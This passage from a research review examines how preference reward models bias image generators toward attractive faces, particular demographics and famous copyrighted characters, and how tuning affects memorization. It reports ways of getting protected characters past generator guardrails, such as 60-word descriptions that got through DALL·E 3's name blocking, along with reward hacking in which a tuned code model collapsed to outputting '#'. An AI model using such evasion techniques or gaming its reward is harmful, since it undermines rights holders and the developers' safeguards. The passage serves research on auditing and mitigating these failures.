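Mannering and colleagues also used the votes to simulate public leaderboards, which rate generators by the comparisons they win. When they matched attractive generated faces with less attractive real ones, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning roughly two-thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. Because the researchers chose these matchups for their contrast, the simulation shows that a leaderboard could be vulnerable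 but doesn't measure how distorted any existing one is.

### From votes to scores to faces

Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits to test whether reward models had learned the same taste. They changed one of 40 attributes at a time, such as age, nose shape or attractiveness, and used the models to score the resulting 16,000 images with the caption "a photo of a face". The correlation between the score and the strength of the attractiveness edit was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3, 0.49 for MPS and 0.30 for ImageReward. For the first four, no other attribute had a stronger correlation.

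The votes are a likely source of this preference. PickScore and HPS v2 are versions of CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, trained further on human choices. When Mannering and colleagues tested CLIP itself, attractiveness was not among the five attributes most strongly correlated with its scores.

The edits may have changed image quality and other things besides attractiveness, so the researchers also used HPSv3, whose training data mixed real and generated images, to score unedited photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two datasets. The association is weaker than with edited faces, but editing artifacts can't explain it.

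Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward shows the weakest bias because its raters' instructions stressed fidelity over personal taste. Their experiment supports this, since participants who ranked by quality were less swayed by attractiveness. But ImageReward also started from a different network, BLIP, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference. With characters, the instructions might even have the opposite effect, because a rater who pays less attention to charm and more to whether Spider-Man looks right has more reason to reward a close likeness.

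Mannering and colleagues then tested whether this preference changes the images that generators produce. They tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2.1 scores and a smaller face generator on PickScore. After each of three passes through the training data, they generated 5,000 faces and estimated their attractiveness with an automatic predictor, which agreed with human labels on 81% of test photographs. Average estimated attractiveness rose in both models, and the faces became younger and more often female.

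They also tried ReNO, which leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts the starting noise step by step to raise the reward. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", images from PixArt-α, an open image generator, initially had an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps guided by HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. With another generator, SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The reward for an attractive face had outweighed the reward for following the prompt.

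Mannering and colleagues found the same taste in attractiveness at three stages: in people's rankings, in reward models' scores and in the output of generators optimized for those scores. The people in their study were not the raters who trained those reward models, so the study doesn't trace one group's preferences through all three stages. Still, it makes it plausible that a preference for recognizable characters passes from raters to generators in a similar way. The findings don't show whether any reward model favors Mario, but if one gave him a large enough bonus, a user who asked for "an original plumber, not Mario" might get Mario anyway.

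### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from the scores. They adjusted each score S according to the face's predicted attractiveness A:

S_adjusted = S + β₀A + β₁

They chose the two constants, β₀ and β₁, to make this quantity as small as possible:

(S − S_adjusted)² + λ × I(A; S_adjusted)

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. In the second, I is mutual information, which measures how strongly a face's adjusted score depends on its attractiveness, and λ sets the term's weight. If attractive faces score too high, β₀ is negative and lowers their scores.

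The researchers fitted the constants on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested them on another 9,000 from each. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of four reward models and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the adjustment and were 0.11 or below after it. They did not tune a generator on the adjusted scores, so it is unknown whether the faces would stop changing.

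The same method could in principle work for characters, with A indicating whether a detector finds a known character in the image. It should then apply only to prompts that don't name a character, since someone who asks for Mario should get him. A harder problem is that generators may draw Mario better than an anonymous plumber. The correction would then remove this real difference in quality along with any bias toward familiar characters.

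Combining several reward models is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compares two images with several scorers and uses the majority's choice for DPO. This can overrule a bias peculiar to one scorer, but not one that most of them share. Four of the five reward models in Mannering and colleagues' study, for example, shared a bias toward attractiveness.

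### When optimization changes who is shown

A generator that starts drawing Mario changes who is in the picture, rather than a quality like attractiveness that many different people can have. Abdel Magid and colleagues studied a change closer to this by testing whether optimizing for a reward alters a person's apparent race or gender when the prompt specifies neither.

The researchers first searched for starting noise that would lead a generator to draw, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then used ReNO to raise the reward and reclassified the person by comparing the new image with portraits of people with self-reported race and gender. On average across three generators, 89.2% of the images that first showed a non-White person showed a White person after optimization with HPS. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP.

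Two findings suggest that the rewards played a large part in this shift. The rates differed widely between scorers, and non-White people mostly stayed non-White when the researchers reversed the objective to lower the reward. The generators may also have contributed, since they usually draw White doctors and could have drifted back to that default once the noise changed. The classifier adds some uncertainty, especially to the CLIP results, because it relied on a version of CLIP.

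ImageReward had the weakest bias toward attractive faces in Mannering and colleagues' tests, yet here optimizing with it changed most of the people it could have changed. Instructions that reduce one bias evidently don't remove others. Optimizing with ImageReward turned more than 39% of the women into men, whereas Mannering and colleagues' optimization with HPSv2.1 changed 61 faces from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Both the prompts and the reward models differed, so a bias found in one setting may not hold in another.

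Abdel Magid and colleagues looked for the cause in the scores themselves, using the audit described in the first section. On average, prompts about occupations accounted for about 27 of the 30 largest gender differences. Many occupations with a female majority still produced higher scores for men, while the reverse did not happen, so the scores reflect more than how often men and women actually hold these jobs.

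The gender effect was weaker in a dataset whose images included uniforms and workplaces. Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that richer context leaves less room for demographic assumptions. If that also applies to characters, a bias toward Mario would be strongest with short prompts and plain backgrounds. But some context, such as green pipes and floating bricks, would probably make Mario a better match.

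### Typical subjects with the wrong details

A study of animals and objects comes closer to separating the effect of a familiar subject from the effect of a correct image. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) paired each prompt with two images. One showed an unusual member of a category with every detail correct, and the other showed a typical member with one detail wrong, such as a number, a color or a position. For a prompt about an animal near a pond with exactly one small branch, the correct image showed a cockroach and one branch, while the incorrect image showed a cat and did not meet the branch condition.

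The full benchmark has 45,400 pairs, made with three image generators and filtered with two vision-language models. The correct and incorrect images scored almost the same on automatic measures of technical quality. For 900 pairs, human annotators also chose the image that better matched the prompt. The table shows how often people and several automatic scorers favored the correct image. The "people" category compared subjects who fit social stereotypes with ones who did not.

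| Judge or scorer | Type | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | Asked about fit with the prompt | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore | Image–text matching | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore | Reward model | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPS v2 | Reward model | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| ImageReward | Reward model | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | General model asked to judge correctness | 56% | 51% | 54% |

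Random guessing would be right half the time. PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIPScore did much worse, so a failure to detect the wrong detail doesn't fully explain their results. If a scorer can't distinguish one branch from two, the main remaining difference between the images is the animal, and these scorers usually gave the cat the higher score. For them, the benchmark is almost a direct test of which subject they favor. ImageReward performed close to chance, with a modest advantage for correct images of objects.

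CLIPScore uses CLIP as a scorer without any training on human preferences, and it did as badly as the reward models built on CLIP. The bias toward typical subjects therefore probably comes from CLIP's original training on captioned images rather than from the raters. Mannering and colleagues found the opposite pattern for attractiveness, which strongly affected most reward models but did not stand out in CLIP. A reward model could favor Mario for the same reason it favors the cat, because his image appeared so often in the training data beside words like "videogame" and "plumber". In that case, reward models could favor familiar subjects even if raters do not.

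The human results also don't show whether the first link holds. Roy and colleagues asked people which image matched the prompt better, not which one they liked more. Someone may correctly choose the cockroach and still prefer the cat. People may also like cats for reasons that have little to do with how typical cats are, and the automatic quality measures would not detect that preference.

Training can reduce this bias. Roy and colleagues trained their own scorer, ProtoScore, on about 12,000 examples of the same kind, and it favored the correct image in 91% to 98% of test pairs. However, its agreement with individual human choices was modest. Training a scorer to treat penguins and robins equally as birds also might not stop it from favoring Mario over an unknown plumber.

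### The missing test with characters

None of these studies pairs a protected character with a generic equivalent. Roy and colleagues' cat is typical but not a particular cat that anyone would recognize. Mannering and colleagues' celebrities are particular people, but the participants may not have known them. Mario is recognizable whether the prompt is "a video game plumber" or "a plumber fixing a sink", but he is the typical answer only to the first. A scorer that favors typical subjects should raise his score only for the first prompt, while one that rewards recognition should raise it for both.

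Roy and colleagues' method would need little change to include Mario. One image could match the prompt by showing an anonymous game plumber beside exactly one green pipe, while the other showed Mario beside two. If reward models gave the Mario image the higher score while people chose the correct one, that would be evidence of a bias in the scores. Testing people for the same bias would require asking raters which image they preferred when both showed one pipe and were equally well drawn.

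## What tuning does to material a model has memorized

Preference tuning starts with a generator that has already memorized some of its training data. Tuning could make the generator reproduce that material more or less often, or memorize new material from the preference data. The most detailed measurements of these effects come from language models that write code. Nobody appears to have published a count of copied pictures or characters before and after preference tuning for an image or video generator. Experiments with image generators show that tuning reduces variety, that further training can hide memorized pictures without removing them, and that a suitable reward can make copying rarer.

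### A controlled experiment with code

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tracks training data through each stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference tuning that uses a separate reward model.

Their main generator was Gemini Nano-1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters, which they trained to fill in missing code. To control what it saw in training, they had a larger model write 6,554 short Python programs. In 1,489 programs that opened a file, they replaced the file's path with one of 100 invented paths that looked private, such as a research folder under someone's name. Each path appeared in about 15 programs. They used roughly 3,500 other programs to test memorization of ordinary code.

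The researchers removed a piece of a program and had the model fill the gap. They counted the piece as memorized if the model reproduced it to within about 10%, measured by the number of edits needed to match the original, and a control model that had never trained on these programs did not. The control excludes code that any competent model could produce without having memorized it, such as a closing bracket.

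The researchers first tested memorized material that the reward model had not been trained to favor. After standard fine-tuning on the programs, the generator had memorized 319 examples of ordinary code. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model that had not been trained on the programs and gave nearly the same scores to private-looking and ordinary paths.

Between 43% and 47% of the 319 examples stayed memorized, with little difference between strong and weak KL penalties. By the paper's own threshold, slightly more than half did not, although its abstract says that most memorized examples survive. The test couldn't have detected an increase in memorization because it followed only examples that the generator had already memorized.

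Reinforcement learning did not make the private-looking paths more common. The generator produced them in 54.8% of completions beforehand. The rate stayed at 54.8% with the strongest KL penalty, but fell to 46.8% with a weaker one and 12.6% with the weakest. These paths are a closer parallel to Mario than the 319 examples are, since each path appeared in many programs, much as Mario appears in many pictures. The reward didn't favor the paths, and the generator produced them less often unless the KL penalty was strong enough to prevent it. The penalty can therefore preserve memorized material, as it seemed to preserve the toy version of "a purple bear" in Zhang and Liu's experiment.

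Pappu and colleagues then did the reverse, training the reward model on the programs but showing the generator only the code around each gap. After reinforcement learning, the generator had memorized 0.9% of the ordinary examples, compared with 17.6% for a generator trained on them directly. It never produced the private-looking paths, although the reward model scored them highly. The directly trained generator produced them in 50% of completions.

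A reward model returns only a score for each output, so the generator had to produce a private-looking file path before it could get the high score for one, and it had almost no chance of producing one by accident. The researchers found no clear case of memorization, even with a weak KL penalty and a reward model trained only on the programs with file paths.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), a direct preference method related to DPO, gave a different result. Two Gemma models trained with IPO (about 2 and 7 billion parameters) memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the ordinary examples. Only 0.6% of the examples with file paths were memorized. IPO trains on the text of the preferred answers, so the model can learn that text even if it would never have written it. The size of the gap between IPO and reinforcement learning is uncertain because the reinforcement learning result came from a different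 model.

### Rewarding what a generator can already produce

Famous characters present a combination that these experiments left out. An image generator can already draw Mario, and the reward model may favor him.

| Material | Had the generator memorized it? | Did the reward favor it? | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Yes, 319 examples | No | 43–47% of them still memorized |
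| Private-looking paths | Yes, in 54.8% of completions | No | 12.6–54.8% of completions |
| Ordinary code | No | Yes | 0.9% memorized |
| Private-looking paths | No | Yes | None appeared |
| Mario in an image generator | Yes | Possibly | Not tested |

Pappu and colleagues had both parts of the missing experiment, a generator that often produced the private-looking paths and a reward model that favored them. They didn't tune the generator with that reward model because they mainly wanted to know whether private preference data could leak. In theory, doing so should have made the paths more common. If the reward for a path had exceeded the reward for an equally good alternative by β, the weight of the KL penalty, the paths' share would have risen from 54.8% to 77% in the ideal tuned model.

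In one of their failed runs, which used the weakest KL penalty and a reward model trained on all the programs, the generator ended up answering every request with "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python. Comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the ordinary programs, all of which the researchers had labeled as good. They suspect that the reward model had learned to associate comments with a high score. The generator could easily produce comments from the start, so reinforcement learning could find and amplify them. The "#" was neither memorized material nor a useful answer, but the run shows that a reward can make a model replace all its other outputs with one it could already produce.

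Like sharpening, preference tuning with a reward model should mainly change how often the generator produces famous characters such as Mario, rather than teach it new characters.

Direct preference methods could do both. Image preference datasets contain pictures from several generators, so a generator tuned with DPO might learn a character from the chosen pictures even if it couldn't draw that character before. The IPO results make this plausible, but the experiment used text, and the low figure for file paths shows that direct training on preferences doesn't always cause memorization.

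Fine-tuning on top-rated images could also teach a model to produce near copies, because it is ordinary training on a selected set. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) measured how closely a generator's images resembled Imagenette, a small photo collection, before and after fine-tuning on it. The resemblance was much higher afterward, so the generator had learned to copy during fine-tuning. Repeating a picture in the training set increased copying much more when the caption stayed the same than when it varied. Repeating a popular picture of Mario in a set of top-rated images could have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't select images by preference.

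### Loss of variety in image generators

Reward tuning often makes an image generator's outputs more alike, even when it doesn't cause copying. In *Towards Better Alignment*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned a generator to fit its prompts better. They used denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), a reinforcement learning method that treats each denoising step as a decision and scores the finished image. After tuning, the generator drew only cartoon bears for the prompt "a bear washing dishes".

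Hu and colleagues attribute this to the original training data, which often shows such scenes as cartoons. Cartoon images therefore tend to score higher, and the generator learns to produce the style even though the prompt doesn't mention it. The prompt "a video game plumber" could lead to Mario in much the same way, through an association in the training data that the reward reinforces. But a cartoon style is broader than one character, and a generator can draw cartoon bears without copying a known one.

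Their remedy is to pause denoising partway, produce several images from the same unfinished picture, and train on the best and worst of them. Because these images share broad features such as style, their scores differ mostly for other reasons. Training begins with the last denoising steps and gradually includes earlier ones. If an unfinished picture already showed Mario's outline, most of the images made from it would show him too, so comparing them would do little to make the generator favor him over an anonymous plumber. That protection would weaken once training reached the early steps, when the subject may not yet be settled.

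Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to measure this loss of variety. Its 3,200 prompts include 800 each for identity, style, layout and tone. Keywords in the prompts request specific attributes, so a generator that gives everyone the same face fails to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues note that a KL penalty can slow the loss of variety, but developers must find the right strength by trial and error.

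Most measures of variety don't record who appears in the images. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) measures variety as the average visual difference between pairs of images. A generator that drew Mario every time could score well by changing his pose and surroundings. The paper also describes a failure called semantic collapse, in which excessive tuning makes the content unrecognizable. That would make recognizable famous characters less common.

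Some of the loss of variety is avoidable. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reduces it by varying the prompts during training, filtering out images with outlying rewards, and adding a reward for differences among images made for the same prompt. Variety was 4% to 81% higher than with other methods at the same level of fit with the task. A reward for variety might discourage a generator from drawing Mario for every plumber prompt, but only if the measure of variety gives more weight to a change of character than to a change of background.

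Similar outputs can also be a sign of memorization. When a caption triggers a near copy of a training image, the generator produces almost the same picture whatever the starting noise. A tuned generator may instead do this because one look earns the highest reward, so researchers would need to compare its outputs with the training images to tell the two causes apart.

### Copies that disappear from view

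A fall in copying after tuning could also be misleading. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Finding Dori*, using captions already known to make Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduce training images. They concentrated on 112 images that the model copied almost exactly. They counted an image as memorized if at least one of ten generated pictures scored above 0.7 on SSCD, a network that scores the similarity of two pictures.

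In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the generator only on other images. The share of memorized images it reproduced from their original captions fell from 98% to 6% after ten training passes, rose to 55% after 30, and fell to 21% after 50. The researchers also searched for other inputs that could trigger the same images, by adjusting the numbers that represent the caption inside the generator rather than the caption's wording. This recovered 91% to 100% of the images at every stage.

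Further training had therefore hidden the images without removing them. With the same limit of 50 steps, the search reproduced almost no images that the generator hadn't memorized, so it wasn't just forcing the generator to draw whatever picture the researchers chose. A much longer search could reproduce images the generator hadn't memorized.

Preference tuning might hide near copies in the same way. Hiding them would still help ordinary users, who enter captions and can't adjust the numbers behind them, but it would offer less protection with open models, since anyone can download the weights and run such a search. The same uncertainty applies to the code experiment, because Pappu and colleagues tested memorization only with the original surrounding code.

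Kowalczuk and colleagues removed the images more reliably by using the search in training. They repeatedly found inputs that triggered a memorized image and trained the generator to respond to them with similar pictures that weren't copies. They also trained it on unrelated images to preserve its general ability. After five passes, the search recovered only 2% of the memorized images.

They then used PickScore and HPSv3 to rank five versions of the generator on general prompts, with 1 as the best rank. The original's average rank was 2.61 with PickScore and 2.54 with HPSv3. After the removal, the averages worsened to 3.19 and 3.13, but another round of fine-tuning on unrelated images improved them to 2.74 and 2.71. The memorization rate stayed at 3% after the extra round.

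A generator can therefore lose these near copies and still score almost as well with two common reward models. This suggests that high preference scores don't generally depend on memorized pictures. The ranking used general prompts, so it doesn't show how the reward models would score a near copy against an original picture for the caption that triggers the copy. Ranks also don't show how large the score differences were.

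The results for individual subjects are less reassuring. After the removal and extra fine-tuning, the average PickScore rank for prompts in the "characters" category was 0.38 worse than the original generator's, compared with 0.13 across all categories. HPSv3 showed a similar pattern. But ranks for animals worsened slightly more than ranks for characters with both reward models, so the loss of famous characters doesn't obviously explain the drop. The researchers had removed particular pictures, and the generator would still be able to draw Mario after losing any one picture because it learned him from many.

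### Rewards against copying

Reinforcement learning can also reduce copying if the reward penalizes it. In *RLCP* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2024), the researchers used DDPO to tune SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, with a reward for being different from protected images:

reward = w₁ × difference in content + w₂ × difference in appearance

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each part counts. To compare content, the researchers used the lists of numbers that CLIP assigns to the two images. To compare appearance, they used LPIPS, which is based on the visual features that a neural network detects. They also included a KL penalty.

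They tested the method on more than 1,000 Van Gogh paintings, about 1,000 pictures of cartoon characters and more than 500 portraits. The table shows their combined similarity score and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better for both.

| Images | Similarity before tuning | Similarity after tuning | FID before tuning | FID after tuning |
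|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 55.2% | 28.5% | 13.4 | 18.1 |
| Cartoon characters | 70.2% | 20.8% | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| Portraits | 52.9% | 25.7% | 12.7 | 17.5 |

Similarity fell most for cartoon characters, which suggests that reinforcement learning can push a generator away from them as well as toward them. Three existing concept-erasure methods reduced similarity less but also worsened FID less. Shi and colleagues suggest that FID worsened because avoiding the protected images changes the overall distribution of outputs.

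The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the similarity score uses the same two measures as the reward. The generator may have learned to score well on those measures without its images looking equally different to a person. Another result is ambiguous because the paper defines one measure as the distance between generated and training images but treats a lower value as less copying. A low similarity score also doesn't show that a character is gone, since Mario can remain recognizable in a picture that differs greatly from the original. Van Gogh's paintings are out of copyright, so those results are about imitation rather than infringement.

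*Steering Away from Memorization* (Karnik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning without changing the generator's weights. Its method, RADS, trains a small separate network to adjust the numerical form of the prompt at each of 50 denoising steps. The reward is CLIP's score for how well the finished image matches the prompt. A constraint steers the network away from steps that seem likely to lead to a near copy.

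To estimate that risk, the researchers compared the generator's noise predictions with and without the prompt. The difference tends to be unusually large when a caption triggers a memorized image. The network has to act early because, in one example, the generator reproduced the training image after following the prompt for only the first two steps.

The researchers tested RADS on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with captions known to trigger copies. The most relevant comparison for preference tuning is a version trained only on the reward, without the constraint on copying. The table shows the average SSCD similarity to the training image and the CLIP score. Since RADS compresses and reconstructs the prompt's numerical representation before adjusting it, the researchers also tested compression and reconstruction alone.

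| Version | Similarity to training image | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.636 | 0.313 |
| Prompt reconstruction only | 0.572 | 0.305 |
| Reward only | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Reward and constraint | 0.230 | 0.291 |

The reward alone left much of the copying in place, but adding the constraint cut it by more than half. The full method also lowered similarity from 0.503 to 0.145 on 3,000 captions from a separate collection, though the images matched their prompts less well.

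Training on the reward alone didn't increase copying either. Similarity was lower than with prompt reconstruction alone, but the CLIP score was also slightly lower, so the training apparently hadn't raised the reward. The experiment therefore can't show whether copying would increase if the reward rose. The reward also measured fit with the prompt rather than human preference.

Karnik and colleagues argue that near copies inflate CLIP scores because the generator has learned the training image and its caption together. If so, a reward for matching the prompt could favor copying even when no rater recognizes the source. But their own comparisons suggest the effect may be small. NeMo, a method that disables neurons associated with memorized images, reduced similarity from 0.636 to 0.415, while the average CLIP score barely changed, from 0.313 to 0.312.

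Some of the captions name real people and fictional characters, such as "Michael Fassbender to Star In Assassin's Creed Movie". For that caption, RADS produced more varied images instead of repeating the memorized one. SSCD measures whether an image is a copy, not whether the actor is recognizable. Because the reward is higher for images that match the caption, RADS could avoid copying the original photograph and still reproduce Fassbender's face.

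## What extraction studies show image models reproduce

Most leading image generators in early 2026 would draw recognizable protected characters, often from prompts that didn't name them. The evidence comes from extraction studies, which prompt a model to find out what training material it reproduces. Early studies looked for near copies of single pictures, and later ones looked for characters and faces. None compared a generator before and after preference tuning, but they give a rough idea of how much protected material a generator already produces, which limits what tuning could amplify.

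### Fourteen generators in March 2026

Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, reported in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. They tried to get 14 image generators to draw 201 subjects: superheroes and villains, other comic and cartoon characters, video game characters, celebrities and company logos. The researchers work for Sony, which owns film and game franchises. They ran three open models themselves and used 11 commercial services from Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Runway and Stability AI, so the results for the services reflect any filters around the model as well as the model itself.

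Each subject had nine prompts. Three named it, as in "A depiction of Wonder Woman (comic superhero/villain - DC Comics)." The other six described its appearance in about 30 words, about 60 words or a list of keywords. The researchers requested two images per prompt and used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to check whether each image showed any recognizable character, celebrity or logo. They counted a refused prompt as producing none.

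Every generator produced recognizable subjects at a rate above 10%, and six exceeded 40%. The average rate was about 50% for prompts that named the subject and 27% to 28% for prompts that didn't. The open models never refused, and their rates were 34% for FLUX.1-dev, 35% for PixArt-Sigma and 44% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The three strictest services, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80% of prompts that named the subject and had overall rates of 14% to 19%. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused only 11% of all prompts but also had a low rate, 18%, perhaps because OpenAI rewrites prompts before the model receives them.

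The table shows the averages across all 14 generators for unnamed prompts of about 60 words.

| Subject described | Refused | Recognizable subject detected |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 15% | 48% |
| Company logos | 2% | 31% |
| Video game characters | 8% | 28% |
| Other comic and cartoon characters | 9% | 27% |
| Celebrities | 6% | 8% |

The prompts partly explain the gap between superheroes and celebrities. The keywords for Wonder Woman included a golden lasso, a tiara and a star emblem, which identify her almost as clearly as her name does. The description of the actor Daniel Craig mentioned short, dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jawline, traits that fit thousands of men. Vaguer prompts, such as "a video game plumber", would probably have produced fewer characters.

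The detector may also have inflated the rates. On 14,809 images the researchers labeled by hand, its accuracy was 67.7% and its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 71.3%. These figures imply that it flagged about 86% of the images that showed the intended subject and about 48% of those that didn't. Some of the images in the second group may have shown a different character, which the detector was supposed to flag. Its false-alarm rate must also have been much lower for ordinary faces, since it flagged only 8% of results for the longer celebrity descriptions. But it could easily have mistaken an invented caped hero for an existing one.

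More famous subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less famous ones, although the services refused them slightly more often. The models may produce famous subjects more often because they saw more pictures of them in training. Hoag and colleagues note that the detector is also more likely to recognize famous subjects, which would exaggerate the difference.

For preference tuning, the rate for each prompt matters more than the average. If every description produces its character 28% of the time, tuning could raise or lower the rate for all of them. If 28% of the descriptions always produce the character and the rest never do, tuning has almost nothing to change. Comparing the two images for each prompt would help distinguish these cases, since they would always agree in the second, but the published results are averages.

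### Near copies of single pictures

In an early extraction study, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues recovered near-identical copies of training images from image generators. According to *GenEAva* (2025), a paper on generating cartoon avatars, they showed that captions from LAION could trigger such copies. Hong, Hutson and colleagues report in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) that the study recovered more than a thousand training images from several diffusion models.

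In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2023), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues started from the generated images instead and retrieved the closest training picture for each. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) says they found that a "nontrivial fraction" of the images replicated all or part of a training picture.

The number of copies found by prompting a model with training captions doesn't show how often copies appear in everyday use, since few users would type the caption of a particular web image. The number also depends on how often each image was repeated in the training data and how similar two images must be to count as a match.

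In a later study, the broad safety benchmark *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 10,000 entries from a filtered version of LAION and kept about 1,000 related to people's names and personal lives. They gave these captions to eight generators and compared the results with the original pictures. No near copies were evident, but the generators reproduced specific celebrities, objects and layouts, as well as the watermarks of the photo agency Getty Images. OpenAI's DALL·E models refused up to 10% of requests for images of people. The lack of near copies would be expected if copying is concentrated in a small number of heavily repeated pictures.

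The benchmark's similarity score compares the two images with CLIP, so a different man in a similar suit and setting could score well. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a celebrity appeared. Amazon's Nova Canvas had the highest average similarity, 0.78, but the lowest rate of recognizable subjects in the Sony test. DALL·E 3 had the lowest similarity, 0.63, which the researchers attribute partly to its artistic style. Preference tuning that gave a generator a more polished style could lower this score even if the same celebrities kept appearing.

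### Fifty characters with and without their names

He and colleagues tested 50 characters, including Mario, Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, from 18 studios and subsidiaries. They gave each generator one prompt per character and counted how many characters GPT-4V recognized in the images. To check GPT-4V's accuracy, they compared its answers on 200 images with the majority judgment of six researchers. It agreed with the majority 82.5% of the time when asked without naming the character, and 69% of the time when the question named the character. On another 50 characters, again without naming them in the question, it was right 80% of the time.

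A second score measured how well the image fit the user's intent. For each character, the researchers described what might satisfy a user, such as "a cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. Another model then estimated the probability that the image matched that description, so an unfamiliar cartoon mouse can score as well as Mickey. A score of about 0.75 indicates a good fit and 0.33 a poor one.

The main experiments used Playground v2.5, an open model. Given only a name, it produced about 30 of the 50 characters. Given a description of about 60 words without the name, it produced about 24, although a later set of runs averaged 21. Given five keywords that often appear with the name in LAION captions, it produced about 20, and with 20 such keywords it produced more characters than with the full descriptions.

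The keyword results are closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary user would see by accident. GPT-4 listed 50 words associated with each character, and the researchers picked those most closely tied to its name. "Videogame, plumber" is striking because both words are generic, but other characters needed more distinctive keywords.

Misspelling a character's name usually stopped the model from producing the character. With one letter replaced at random, the model produced 8 of the 50 characters, and with three replaced it produced one. Adding an unrelated word such as "dancing" made little difference. OpenAI blocked requests to DALL·E 3 for characters by name, but the researchers still obtained recognizable characters from it with 60-word descriptions.

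### Changing the prompt

He and colleagues then tried to keep the characters out of the images without retraining the models. One method was prompt rewriting, in which GPT-4 replaced the character's name with a description of someone else. They based GPT-4's instructions on those they believed OpenAI used for DALL·E 3.

The other method was a negative prompt, a list of things to avoid. At each denoising step, the generator makes one prediction for the prompt and another for the negative prompt, then moves the image toward the first and away from the second. The table shows how many of the 50 characters Playground v2.5 produced, averaged over three runs.

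| Prompt | No negative prompt | Character's name as negative prompt | Name and 10 keywords as negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.3 | 23.7 | 20.7 |
| Rewritten prompt | 14.3 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

Neither prompt rewriting nor negative prompts were enough alone, but together they removed most of the characters. The phrase "Copyrighted character" did not help as a negative prompt. When the prompt was the character's name, the count stayed at 30.3, so the negative prompt apparently had to identify the specific character. Rewriting tended to fail when the new prompt still contained words closely tied to the character. Failed rewrites contained an average of 0.67 of the top five LAION keywords, compared with 0.39 for successful ones.

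To use the character's name as a negative prompt, a developer must first identify which character a prompt might produce. The researchers assumed this was possible and tested part of it separately. A language model was 95% accurate at judging whether 200 character descriptions and 200 ordinary prompts resembled a copyrighted character, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of the ordinary prompts. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025) later tested other changes to the prompt on the same 50 characters in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*.

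Removing the characters barely affected how well the images matched the user's intent. Images scored 0.75 with the original names and 0.81 with rewritten prompts and the full negative prompt, perhaps because the rewritten prompts were more detailed. A reward that measured only this match would probably give Mickey little advantage over another cartoon mouse. Human raters might still prefer Mickey, but the researchers didn't ask people which images they liked.

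### Why comparing models does not isolate tuning

He and colleagues tested four open image models and one video model in the same way, with names alone and with the combined safeguards. Comparing the models that had preference tuning with those that did not might seem to show the effect of that tuning.

| Model | Characters produced from names, out of 50 | Characters produced with rewriting and negative prompts |
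|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd IF | 33.7 | 2.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| Playground v2.5 | 30.3 | 4.3 |
| VideoFusion (video) | 28.3 | 11.3 |
| PixArt-α | 24.7 | 4.7 |

Playground v2.5 is the clearest case of a model built with human preferences in mind. Its technical report, *Playground v2.5* (2024), lists alignment with human preference for aesthetic quality as one of three main results, especially for fine details in images of people. This establishes the aim, but developers can pursue it by choosing better training pictures or by using the kinds of preference tuning described earlier.

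The best comparison in the table is with SDXL, because Playground kept that model's architecture. He and colleagues also used the same guidance strength and number of denoising steps for both. Playground v2.5 produced slightly fewer characters than SDXL, which doesn't support the idea that aligning a model with human taste makes it draw them more often. But the gap is less than three characters out of 50. The count for Playground v2.5 varied by nearly two from run to run, and the detector was wrong about one image in six.

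Even a large gap could have other causes:

- **Training data.** A model that saw more pictures of Mario is more likely to draw him, whatever its developers did afterward.
- **Size.** A larger network may have more capacity to memorize particular characters.
- **Text encoder.** If one model's encoder represents "video game plumber" and "Mario" more similarly, the prompt is more likely to produce him.

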